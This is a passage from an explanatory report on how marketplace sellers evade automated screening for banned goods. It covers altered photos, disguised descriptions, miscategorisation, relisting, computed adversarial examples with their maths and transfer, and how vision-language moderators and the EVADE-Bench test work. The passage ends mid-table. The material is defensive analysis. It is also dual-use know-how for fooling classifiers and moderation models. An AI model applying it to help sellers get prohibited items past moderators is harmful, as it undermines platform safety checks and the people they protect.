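
The shares add up to more than 100% because many pictures combined several changes. All of these changes are visible to a person. Yuan and colleagues also searched for pictures with almost imperceptible alterations that got past all four detectors, and found none. To check that their search tool could find such pictures, they made 200 with alterations computed to fool Yahoo's model. The model missed all 200, and the tool flagged 196. This is good evidence that these advertisers were not using computed alterations in 2018, but it cannot rule out that sellers have started since.

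Yahoo's model caught 39.7% of the 4,353 pictures, Baidu's 35.5%, Google's 30.1% and Clarifai's 28.5%. More than a third (35.6%) got past all four. These rates understate the detectors' performance, because the team had already discarded every picture that all four caught. Together the four caught about 2,800 of the pictures, roughly 1,075 more than Yahoo's model alone. The discarded pictures don't affect this gain from combining detectors, because Yahoo's model had caught them too. Mercari gained much less from adding an outside service to its own model, but its test did not concentrate on deliberately altered photos.

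A controlled test supports the idea that the alterations caused at least some of the misses. The team applied five of the seven kinds of change, at several strengths, to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and ran the altered pictures through Google's and Yahoo's detectors. Each kind of change could lower the scores, and the two detectors were weak against different kinds. That would explain why the combination did so much better than any single model.

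The count of 4,353 is a poor guide to how common such pictures were. On a test set of 500 images, half of them altered advertisements, the search tool had 91% precision and 85% recall, and it wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other images. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 340,000 images in the full collection, far more than the total it reported. The test images must therefore have differed from the full collection, so the 85% recall may not hold for the full collection either. The tool also ignores any picture without text or a QR code.

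In a smaller search on Twitter, Yuan and colleagues found six such pictures among 80,000 images, or about one in 13,000. They attribute the difference to China's stricter ban on pornography, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise it. If they are right, a marketplace that tightens enforcement of a ban should expect more altered listings, and a classifier tested on older photos may do worse on new ones.

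### Which people the photo has to fool

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have often assumed that an attacker must make changes too small for people to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers are under that constraint. They distinguish five sets of rules:

- Indistinguishable change: the attacker starts from a given image, and people must be unable to see any difference.
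- Content-preserving change: the attacker starts from a given image and may alter it visibly, but it must still show the same thing, such as the same person.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit any image that looks genuine to a person.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit any image with the required content, such as a cat, but not necessarily a particular cat.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything.

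Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that people can't notice, but found no compelling example. They point out that attackers often have easier options. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over instead of designing a subtle sticker. In another of their examples, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture or add a large border, because viewers want to see the fight and will put up with the altered picture.

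Most evasion in marketplace listings works because someone who wants a banned rifle will tolerate a strange photo of one. A seller with a single used rifle has to show that rifle, so they can only alter the photo in ways that preserve its content. A seller with a large stock can use any picture of the right type of gun, including one taken specially to confuse the software, so a defence that only recognises slightly altered versions of known photos would not be enough.

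Some photos have to look innocent to people as well as to the classifier. A moderator who sees a half-covered rifle has no reason to ignore it, and a user might report it. Platforms can therefore make evasion harder by sending odd-looking photos to reviewers, because the seller then needs a photo that buyers understand but reviewers find harmless. Sellers who pass off counterfeits as genuine also have to avoid badly distorted photos, which would put buyers off.

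### Changes to the photo

Covering, cropping or distorting a photo defeats the image classifier by removing or obscuring the features it learned to use. Yuan and colleagues compared what the first layer of Yahoo's network extracted from a picture before and after each kind of change, and found that the edge features were much poorer afterward. Later layers build on those features, so the loss affects them too.

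How much a seller can alter an image without losing customers depends on what buyers need to see. A pornographic advertisement can lose a good deal of detail and still attract attention, but a firearm listing may not be able to. An assault rifle differs from a permitted hunting rifle in particular parts, and a blur that hides those parts from a classifier may also hide them from a customer. The same applies to the fine cross-hatching in ivory. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how many people responded to the altered advertisements, so the number of customers lost through the alterations is unknown.

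Platforms can exploit the seller's need to leave something recognisable. The researchers' search tool did this by examining each person in a picture separately, so an advertiser would have to disguise every revealing region instead of degrading the picture as a whole. A marketplace could do the same with an object detector. It could also score each photo in a listing separately and act on the highest score, since a seller who hides the item in most photos may still show it clearly in one. This would increase false alarms, because a permitted listing with ten photos has ten chances to be flagged by mistake.

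An altered photo is only weak evidence that a listing is prohibited. Ordinary sellers also take blurred photos, and some cover a face or an address for privacy. Suppose one listing in a thousand is prohibited, and 10% of prohibited listings and 1% of permitted listings have a heavily altered photo. Only about 1% of the listings with altered photos would then be prohibited. Signs of alteration are more useful when the listing is suspicious for another reason, such as earlier removals from the seller's account.

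### Meaning moved between photo and text

A seller can also leave the photo alone and change the description. *Disguising Elephant Ivory as Other Materials in the Online Trade*, a study by University of Kent conservation researchers Sofia Venturini and David Roberts, examined listings on eBay's British site for netsuke, small carved objects that hang from the cord of a kimono and are often made of elephant ivory. eBay's ban on ivory was already ten years old at the time, according to Miller's *Elephant ivory continues to be disguised and sold on eBay*. The researchers compared the material each seller declared with their own identification from the photos, and found that sellers usually described elephant ivory as something else. eBay detected and removed only a small fraction of the items that the researchers identified as ivory.

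A false description works because keyword rules match the name of the banned material. Adding more rules has limited benefit. "Ivory" is also the name of a colour, as EcoWatch notes, so a search for the word returns many permitted goods.

The seller loses buyers who search for the material by name. This loss may be small for netsuke, because collectors already know what many of them are made of and can judge the photo themselves. It would be larger for objects rarely made of ivory. The photo is still evidence, and an image classifier could help most here, although the ivory model with an AUC of 0.81 would make many mistakes. EcoWatch also reports that Roberts had earlier developed an algorithm that identified illegal ivory on eBay with 93% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test listings were ivory.

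The netsuke study has two weaknesses as evidence of evasion. The researchers judged the material from photos, without testing the objects. Some sellers may also have been honestly mistaken, for example about a carving they had inherited.

Even so, the study counts listings that escaped removal, which marketplaces' own figures leave out. The researchers identified prohibited items independently and then checked which ones eBay removed. Such counts are rare, and they are still incomplete because outside researchers miss any item whose photo is too poor or too well disguised for them to identify.

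Sellers can also pair a harmless photo with words or contact details that tell buyers what is really on offer, which leaves the image classifier nothing to detect. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators that enforce the DSA, describes a similar practice on social media, where people trade restricted goods using slang, emojis and pointers to outside sites. People who don't know the slang can't find the goods, so the seller reaches fewer buyers.

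Contact details can be valuable evidence because customers have to be able to use them. In the Chinese advertisements, one QR code appeared in 669 different pictures. Some advertisers had also altered their codes. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of 1,430 QR codes, but the messaging app that customers used could. A platform that checks codes should therefore use software that reads them at least as well as its users' apps do. According to the Board, some marketplaces already detect and remove links that lead buyers off the site.

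### The wrong category

Sellers can evade detection by listing a prohibited item under an unrelated category when the category determines which checks apply or how strict they are. Marketplaces have good statistical reasons to vary their checks this way.

Suppose a photo is 50 times as likely to appear in a prohibited listing as in a permitted one. In hunting gear, where 2% of listings are prohibited, a listing with this photo has about a 51% chance of being prohibited. In a category where one listing in 10,000 is prohibited, the chance is only about 0.5%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the marketplace should block any listing with more than a 10% chance of being prohibited. It would therefore block this listing in hunting gear but publish it in the other category.

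The calculation fails because it relies on the category the seller chose, which may not match the item. One remedy is to use the base rate for the kind of product in the photo. A rifle filed under kitchenware would then have the same threshold as one filed under hunting gear. Walmart's routing already resists misfiling in a similar way, because it depends on the content of the photo.

Misfiling also makes the item harder for buyers to find. Buyers who browse hunting gear, or filter their search by category, won't see a listing under kitchenware. The seller then depends on people finding it through the title or a link from elsewhere, and a title clear enough for buyers to find may trigger a keyword rule.

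A mismatch between a listing's photo and its category is a useful sign of evasion, but it is also common among honest sellers. Toys, books and posters can legitimately show a rifle, and people misfile goods by accident. The Board reports that some marketplaces use automated tools to identify deliberate miscategorisation of prohibited goods, and that some correct wrong categories. It gives no figures for either practice, so it is unclear from its reports how much of the misfiling is deliberate or how often the tools are right.

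### Relisting and new accounts

Marketplaces told the Board that removed products reappear with superficial changes to their details, and that sellers return under the same or different identities. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the European Commission cited the same problem in its investigation of AliExpress.

Relisting takes advantage of the fact that removing a listing leaves the seller with the goods and another chance to offer them. If a system catches each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

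1 − r^n

If a classifier has 90% recall, a seller who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one prohibited listing through. If the marketplace closes the account at the third violation and the seller can't open another, the chance falls to 27%. Limiting accounts can therefore reduce evasion as much as improving the classifier.

Real attempts are not independent. The same model gives an unchanged photo the same score each time, so uploading it again doesn't help a seller pass the image check. A seller who learns from each rejection may do better than the formula suggests.

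An established business loses a lot by starting again, because a new account has no sales history or reviews and previous customers may not find it. Someone who runs many disposable accounts loses much less. In the largest advertising campaign that Yuan and colleagues found, 1,314 accounts posted 1,325 altered pictures in three months.

Repetition also leaves the clearest traces of any tactic. In that campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 pictures were variants of one image. Across the whole collection, 3,981 of the 4,353 pictures shared explicit content with at least one other. The advertisers evidently found it easier to alter an old picture than to make a new one, so software that recognises edited copies can help find these pictures. The researchers linked pictures that had the same explicit content or contact details and recovered 19 campaigns of more than ten pictures each. A platform can thus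 use one known violation to find many others, including some that its classifier missed. However, advertisers also appeared to take pictures from one another and erase the original contact details, so a shared picture does not prove that two accounts belong to the same people.

A seller whose altered picture gets past the detectors may still lose the account later. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 (89%) of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted altered pictures. On Weibo, 399 of 472 accounts were still active, but the researchers had finished collecting pictures there only five days earlier, so Weibo had had less time to act.

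Marketplaces told the Board about several measures against returning sellers. Some verify sellers' identities or require proof of business registration. Others stop repeat offenders from reopening a store, or pay outside firms to sample live listings for products that have come back. The Board's evidence covers February 2025 to February 2026 and comes largely from the risk assessments of 25 very large platforms and search engines, including Amazon, AliExpress, Shein and Temu, but not eBay. It establishes that relisting is a recognised problem on large marketplaces. Because the Board describes risks and does not count incidents, its findings don't show how often relisting succeeds or which measure reduces it most.

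Identity checks at registration can also miss hijacked accounts. Yuan and colleagues judged that advertisers had taken over 166 of the still-active Tieba accounts and 211 of the Weibo accounts from ordinary users. Such an account has a real owner and a genuine history, and may have passed every check when it was opened, so a sudden change in what it posts is better evidence than its registration details. Many of the hijacked Weibo accounts had published nothing of their own for months or years before they began posting advertisements under other people's posts.

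## Pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier

A classifier can fail on an altered photo that looks unchanged to people, whereas blurring a photo or covering part of it is visible. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". Researchers now use the term for any input that someone has altered, often by computation, to make a model misclassify it.

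An invisible change to a photo would suit a seller of banned goods because it would neither put off buyers nor show moderators that the image had been altered. But a moderator who opened the listing would still see the banned item, so the change helps only if no moderator reviews the listing.

### The set of allowed changes

A digital photo usually stores three numbers for each pixel, the brightness of red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, where the smallest possible step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Researchers often define the allowed changes by a limit, ε (epsilon), on how far each number may move:

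|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here xᵢ is one number in the original photo and x′ᵢ is the corresponding number in the altered one. If ε is 1/255, each number can rise or fall by at most one step, and few people would notice any difference.

Robust accuracy is the share of test photos that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered photos correctly, but for 550 of those, at least one allowed change would make it fail. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 40%. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the photo unaltered counts as an allowed change.

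Testers can't try every possible change to a photo. Even with only three options for each colour value in a photo 224 pixels on each side, the number of possible pictures has more than 71,000 digits. Testers instead search for a change that causes an error, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) retested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and got past seven of them. Some defences had only made the standard search fail. A published robust accuracy is therefore often an upper limit that a better search may lower.

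Robust accuracy is also a poor guide to how a classifier handles cropping or rotation, which change many pixel values by much more than ε. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes this kind of test as standard in research but finds it unclear how well it fits deployed systems. For a marketplace, recall under the worst allowed change would be more informative, because robust accuracy also counts errors on photos of permitted goods, which few sellers want flagged.

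### How invisible changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained these failures with a very simple model. A linear classifier is logistic regression without the final conversion to a probability, applied here directly to the numbers in the photo:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The number of inputs is n, and b is a constant. The score falls furthest if every input with a positive weight goes down by ε and every input with a negative weight goes up by ε. Each shift then lowers the score by ε times the size of that weight. If m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, the total fall is

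ε × m × n

A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels gives the classifier 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the score can fall by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9. Suppose a rifle photo starts with a score of 3, which logistic regression converts to a probability of 95%. This change can lower the score to −2.9 and the probability to 5%, though no pixel has visibly changed.

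The score falls less when the weights are smaller. If they averaged 0.001, it would fall by only 0.59, and the classifier would still give the photo a high rifle score. But for a given average weight, the score falls more when there are more inputs, so photos are more vulnerable than data with only a few dozen inputs.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because about half of the shifts raise the score and half lower it. If all the weights are the same size, random shifts typically move the score by about ε × m × √n, or 0.015. The chosen shifts move it 388 times as far. So a classifier can handle grainy photos and still fail on a computed change. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. A network without special training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Two networks trained on randomly noisy digits misclassified about as many, 86.2%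 and 90.4%.

A change counts as misleading only if the photo still shows the same thing. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), adversarial examples exist for a linear classifier when a photo is closer to the classifier's boundary between two classes than to the true boundary. A photo of a rifle has to change a great deal before it stops showing a rifle, but in the example above, a shift of about half a step per input would bring the score down to zero.

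Real image classifiers are deep networks, which aren't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, partly because engineers design them that way to make training easier. They supported this by misleading several networks with changes calculated as if the networks were linear. In their example with GoogLeNet, an image classifier, changing pixels by roughly the smallest step an image file can store altered the label.

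*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the researchers calculated where those pieces meet along the path from an image to its altered version. The linear explanation implies that both versions should lie on the same piece, but they lay on different ones, and the path crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did. The linear case therefore illustrates how small changes add up, but it is probably an incomplete account of deep networks.

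Both sides accept that the failures happen but disagree about the cause. A newer theoretical paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), addresses how general the failures are in the broad family of networks that includes the ResNet50 Walmart used. A result about most networks of a type cannot show how easily a particular trained classifier fails, so a marketplace would still have to test its own.

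### What an attacker would need to know

The calculation above uses the classifier's weights. For a deep network, the equivalent is the gradient, which lists how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. Anyone with a copy of the model can compute it. Marketplaces normally run their classifiers on their own servers, so sellers don't have a copy.

Some commercial moderation services return a score for each image, so an attacker can see whether a change helped even when the decision stays the same. Sellers on a marketplace usually learn only whether a listing went up and stayed up. Most small changes to a photo don't change that outcome, so a seller learns much less from each attempt.

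Even a removal can be hard to interpret. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) describes how Facebook screens posts in four layers. The first three look for automated activity, illegitimate access to accounts and unusual behaviour, and the fourth uses classifiers to detect content such as nudity or gun sales. A blocked user typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The first layer also stops people from sending many test images in a short time.

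Marketplaces in the European Union can withhold less information from sellers, because the statement of reasons they must give for a removal tells an evading seller something about what went wrong. But the statement can name the rule and the item without revealing a score, so it can be useful to honest sellers without exposing the classifier.

Researchers, and the American standards agency NIST in its 2025 taxonomy, call an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows the model and "black-box" if the attacker doesn't. In a 2023 poster, Apruzzese and colleagues show that the meaning of "black-box" varies. In one paper they quote, the attacker has similar models to practise on, while in another the attacker lacks even the data needed to build one. A black-box attack that succeeds in a paper may therefore depend on much more knowledge than a seller has.

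A 2021 competition gives some idea of how much effort evasion takes when attackers can see a detector's scores. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability for every attempt. Apruzzese and colleagues report that four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team that used 608 was one person, who finished on day 12. The winning pair took 42 days, including time spent waiting to see how their rivals did.

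The winners averaged 32 queries per page. A seller who needed that many attempts for one listing, and lost each account after three violations, would need 11 accounts. The comparison is rough, because the contestants changed code rather than photos and had to get past seven detectors. But the seller wouldn't see any scores, which should make the task harder.

### Transfer from one model to another

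A seller could avoid these attempts by computing the change on a different model, called a surrogate, and hoping that the change also misleads the marketplace's classifier. Researchers call this transfer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* found that adversarial examples made for one network often misled others, including networks with a different number of layers or trained on different images.

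The linear case suggests why. Suppose the surrogate and the marketplace's classifier both have weights of size 0.01, but some have opposite signs. Wherever the signs agree, the shift lowers both scores. Wherever they differ, it lowers the surrogate's score and raises the marketplace's. If q is the share of weights with matching signs, the marketplace's score falls by

(2q − 1) × 5.9

With 75% agreement it falls by about 3, and with 60% by about 1.2. At 50%, the level expected from unrelated models, it doesn't fall. Models that learn the same task from similar photos are likely to agree more often than chance, so some of the effect carries over.

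Transferring an attack from one model to another is usually less reliable than attacking the second model directly. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the examples made for it, but only 40.9% of those made for another network trained to resist such examples. The test images were handwritten digits with visible changes, so the percentages wouldn't apply to product photos.

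The starting network may also matter, because the standard networks that Walmart started from have public weights. A surrogate built on the same network would probably resemble the finished classifier more closely than one built from scratch, though the retrained layers would differ. Keeping the final model secret may therefore not be enough to protect a marketplace that follows this approach.

### What happens to the photo after upload

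Marketplaces often resize and compress photos, and both can weaken a computed change. A site might halve a photo's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. If two pixel values in a block went up one step and two went down, the changes cancel. If each value moves up or down one step at random, the block's average shifts by about three-eighths of a step on average. Changes cancel less where neighbouring pixels move in the same direction. JPEG compression also discards fine variation, and its rounding may erase a change of one step.

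Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, recommend scaling and noise removal to weaken computed changes. These steps take little computing, but they give only a weak guarantee, because someone who knows how a site processes photos can allow for that processing when computing the changes. The defences that failed in 2018 are also a reason not to rely on a step just because it blocks the usual search for such changes.

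The seller also doesn't know the marketplace's threshold. In the linear example, the rifle photo's probability falls to 5%, which is low enough to escape automatic removal on most sites, but a marketplace that sends everything above 2% to review would still review it. A larger ε would lower the score further, but the seller can't tell how large it must be, and at some point the change becomes visible.

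### Evidence on real attackers

The 2018 search of Chinese social media found no sign that advertisers were using invisible computed changes. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for computed changes in another setting, a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers, for example to recognise company logos. Like a seller hiding a banned item, a phisher has to mislead the software while keeping the page recognisable to people.

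The study covered the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most often in July 2022. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain, so an analyst had to check them. Two of the researchers searched these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped after 4,600 pages, when they had found 100 candidates. The other 4,500 pages they reviewed were unlike anything in the training data, often because a company had changed its logo or background.

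The 100 candidates mostly used simple tricks. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 used cropping and 16 left out the company's name. Some pages combined several tricks. The researchers concluded that attackers were using low-effort methods that were unlikely to involve gradient calculations.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that computed changes are rare. The researchers looked only at pages with middling scores. If a computed change works as intended, the detector gives the page a low score, so the page never enters the queue. They also judged the pages by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how anyone made a given page. On their poster, they write, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove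 it (yet)!"

For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues obtained hundreds of pages from a commercial detector of the same kind and found that most were crudely made. Those pages also came from the middle of the score range, so the study has the same gap.

Ji and colleagues partly fill this gap. They collected 451,514 phishing pages that organisations had reported between 2021 and 2023, ran seven detectors on them and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Because the pages came from outside reports, the failures could include pages that a detector had confidently misclassified. The attackers mainly exploited weaknesses in the detection process, imitated harmless logos or made simple changes such as removing a logo. The researchers then computed their own changes to logos, which misled several detectors and transferred between them. The method therefore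 worked in the laboratory, but real attackers in the same period mostly seem not to have used it. The comparison is imperfect because the attackers may have been trying to evade detectors other than the seven in the study.

### The case that sellers could do it

The best argument for expecting sellers to use simple tricks is the expense of computed attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not computing the change. Someone with one rifle to sell is unlikely to build such a tool when a badly lit photo might get past the classifier.

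But a tool has to be built only once, and its users can share the cost. An operation as large as the biggest of the Chinese advertising campaigns could also tolerate many failures. If a change computed on a surrogate had a 10% chance of getting past a marketplace's classifier, trying 20 different photos would give an 88% chance of getting at least one through, by the same formula as for relisting. The true chance would be lower if the site's compression damaged all of them.

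Attackers may not need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to Apruzzese and colleagues' argument by noting that an attacker could generate adversarial examples by trial and error. Even if nobody computes gradients, attackers could still be using software that tries many changes and keeps whatever works. That software needs feedback, though, which marketplaces can limit.

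*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) demonstrates computed pixel changes that stopped two commercial nudity classifiers from flagging an explicit image. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested three commercial image-moderation services with seven simple, visible alterations that require no knowledge of the model, and reports that such alterations can defeat the services. Marketplaces therefore can't dismiss computed changes as a problem only for old or experimental models, though sellers are less likely to bother with them when simpler alterations can work.

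Neither study tested a marketplace's screening for banned goods, and no public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. The closest recent work is *EVADE-Bench* (2025), a collection of Chinese e-commerce material for testing whether models can spot evasion. It describes merchants who use misspellings, slang, emojis and pixelated images, and treats these tactics as fundamentally different from traditional adversarial attacks. Much of it concerns misleading advertising, and because it is a test set rather than a survey of listings, it can't show how often sellers use any method.

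*Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (2020) tested computed patterns, printed and stuck on four products, against the product recognition software of Taobao and JD, two large Chinese marketplaces. In one case the software classified a plastic cup as aluminium foil. The experiment shows a weakness in image recognition, but the patterns were easy to see and the products were legal, so it doesn't show that any seller has used this weakness to hide a banned item.

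Papers still repeat the claim that real attackers avoid gradient-based attacks, but the repetition adds little evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting network intruders, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that real attackers use these attacks and reports no new search for them.

Most sellers of banned goods probably don't compute pixel changes to their photos, because they get little feedback and simpler methods still work. They might have more reason to do so if marketplaces became much better at catching blurred, cropped and covered photos, since an ordinary-looking photo would then be worth more. Large operations with many accounts would have the most to gain.

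## Vision-language models as screeners

An image classifier can detect only the classes it was trained on, so a new ban usually requires more labelled photos. A vision-language model can instead take the written rule as input, along with the photo and the listing's text, and reply in words, for example by naming the rule that the listing breaks. Its ability to read text also gives sellers a new way to mislead it, because it may give more weight to words in a photo than to the object beside them.

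### From a written rule to a decision

An image encoder turns the photo into embeddings. A language model then processes these together with the rule and the listing's text, and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To change the rule, the marketplace edits the prompt (the request it sends to the model) without changing the model.

Published prompts show what a written rule looks like. With the prompt in *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025), the model has to output 1 if an image contains prohibited content and 0 if it doesn't, following a list of detailed rules. One rule covers excessive nudity but exempts artistic and medical images. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses the social network Bluesky's rules. Its prompt defines each label, including one for posts that need no action, and includes the site's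 community guidelines to explain why the rules exist. A marketplace could write a similar prompt that defines an assault rifle, exempts hunting rifles and specifies how to handle toys.

An answer in words has no threshold, but developers can often recover a score. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability. If the prompt allows only 1 or 0, the score is

score = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

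If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The marketplace still has to check how often listings with that score are really prohibited. Some commercial services return only the finished text, so a marketplace using them can't adjust a threshold this way.

### Comparison with a fixed classifier

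The main advantage of a written rule is that it is easy to change. *AdDriftBench* (Song, Zeng and colleagues) describes how reviewing short video adverts gets harder over time. Advertisers change their content to get past review, and platforms revise their guidelines, so the right decision on the same advert can change. A new prompt may be enough for a model to follow revised guidelines, whereas a fixed classifier needs retraining. But a new prompt won't necessarily help with a new disguise, because the model still has to recognise the item.

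Language models may also handle long lists of bans better. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.2 beat every conventional model they tried at sorting illicit marketplace text into 40 unevenly sized categories. The comparison involved no photos, so it is little evidence of how well these models recognise objects.

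Real rules have conditions and exceptions, which a classifier has to learn from examples. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can apply them from the text of the rules. It splits the published policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into single rules and records how these interact. This ability is worth testing because a model can recognise everything in a photo and still make the wrong decision by overlooking an exception.

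A vision-language model can also generate an explanation of its decision. Some of the examples that Xie and colleagues used to train WeChat's models include the evidence as well as the rule and the decision. Such an explanation could help a marketplace write the statement of reasons that European law requires. But the explanation is generated text, not a record of how the model reached its decision, so a moderator should check that the evidence is in the listing.

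Vision-language models need much more computing power than small image classifiers. The smallest WeChat model has 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At two bytes each, they take up 1.6 GB, about 100 times as much as one of Zhuanzhuan's small classifiers. Zhuanzhuan needs a separate classifier for each ban, while one vision-language model can check them all. However, the model also has to process the rules, which in *EVADE-Bench* are 614 to 3,379 tokens long for a single product category.

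A platform can save money by running a cheaper model first. *UNIVID* (2026) describes a video moderation system in which a fast filter first screens everything, and larger models then help with the decisions. It reports that the system reduced missed violations by 42.7% and wrongful flags by 37.0%. These are relative changes, so a platform that previously missed 10% of violations would now miss about 5.7%. Violations that the fast filter clears never reach the larger models, which is also a weakness of Walmart's routing.

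A vision-language model can also use image classifiers as tools. *CompAgent* (2025) gives a model a set of existing vision tools for checking an image against a policy, and developers can add more. A marketplace with a good weapon detector could keep using it as one of these tools.

### How EVADE-Bench tests models

*EVADE-Bench*, presented at the SIGIR conference in 2026, tests how well models apply written rules to material that sellers have disguised. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and other institutions started with 48,000 images and 25,380 texts from real e-commerce sites. They worked with advertising experts to write rules based on Chinese advertising law, and kept 13,961 images and 2,833 texts.

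| Product category | Images | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Health supplements | 4,167 | 773 |
| Height growth | 3,424 | 553 |
| Body shaping | 2,134 | 202 |
| Men's health | 1,738 | 652 |
| Women's health | 1,295 | 211 |
| Weight loss | 1,203 | 442 |

The researchers grouped similar items into clusters and took at most 60 from each to get a varied set. They then ran models of several sizes and discarded as too easy every item on which all the models agreed. Accuracy on the remaining items is therefore probably lower than on ordinary listings.

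Experts labelled each item without seeing the models' answers. If a label differed from the answer of any of three leading models, an expert labelled the item again. If disagreement remained, five experts labelled the item and the most common answer became final. For images, the three models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the benchmark also tests. This process may slightly favour them, since experts did not recheck wrong labels that matched all three models' answers.

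An item can break several rules, so each answer is a set of labels. Let Cᵢ be the model's set for item i, Gᵢ the experts' set and N the number of items. The benchmark uses two measures:

full accuracy = (number of items where Cᵢ = Gᵢ) / N

partial accuracy = (number of items where Cᵢ and Gᵢ share at least one label) / N

If an advert breaks one rule on medical claims and another on guaranteed results, a model that identifies only the first is scored as correct on partial accuracy but not on full accuracy.

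The researchers argue that partial accuracy suits moderators better because they care more about finding a violation than classifying it perfectly, but it is an imperfect substitute for recall. A model that flags a bad advert under the wrong rule gets no credit, although a moderator would still see the advert. "No violation" is also one of the labels, so partial accuracy includes items that the model correctly clears. A model that always named every label would score 100%. Some weaker models labelled the same item both as a violation and as "no violation", which can earn partial credit whichever label is correct.

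### What the models got right

The researchers tested 26 models, some on texts and some on images. In the first image test, each model received only the rules for the relevant product category. In the second, each model received one prompt containing the rules for all six categories, with overlapping rules merged. The table shows results as partial accuracy / full accuracy.

| Images | One category's rules | Merged rules |
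|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 69.2% / 51.4% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 | 58.8% / 23.4% | 64.6% / 56.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% / 27.0% | 64.1% / 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.6% / 25.1% | 64.3% / 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% / 22.1% | 70.6% / 54.5% |

With one category's rules, Claude 3.7 had the best partial accuracy and GPT-4o the best full accuracy, but both were well behind the experts. The experts found the task difficult too. They agreed with one another fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they matched the final labels exactly only about half the time. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an unclear rule.

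Merging the rules improved the results even though it lengthened the prompt to about 7,000 tokens and raised the number of labels from an average of 5 to 26. The old categories overlapped. For instance, weight-loss and health products often promise both weight loss and health benefits. Mercari had a similar problem with its finer classes of adult content.

Some of this gain may come from the scoring, because a model can no longer lose credit for confusing two labels once they are merged. The human experts weren't scored on the merged rules, so Gemini's 70.6% doesn't show that it outperformed them. Gemini's full accuracy was 16 points lower than its partial accuracy, while GPT-4o's was 6 points lower, perhaps because Gemini gave more labels per image.

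Adding examples of violations and permitted content to the merged prompt made less difference for the leading models. GPT-4o's partial accuracy rose by one point and Claude's fell by one and a half. The accuracy of MiniCPM-V 2.6, a much smaller model, fell from 46.7% to 39.6%. A marketplace might therefore do better to remove overlaps between its rules before lengthening the prompt.

### Why the models failed

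The researchers sorted 100 errors from each of three models by cause.

| Cause of error | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not find the rule that applied | 38 | 36 | 46 |
| Found the rule but misunderstood it | 26 | 32 | 33 |
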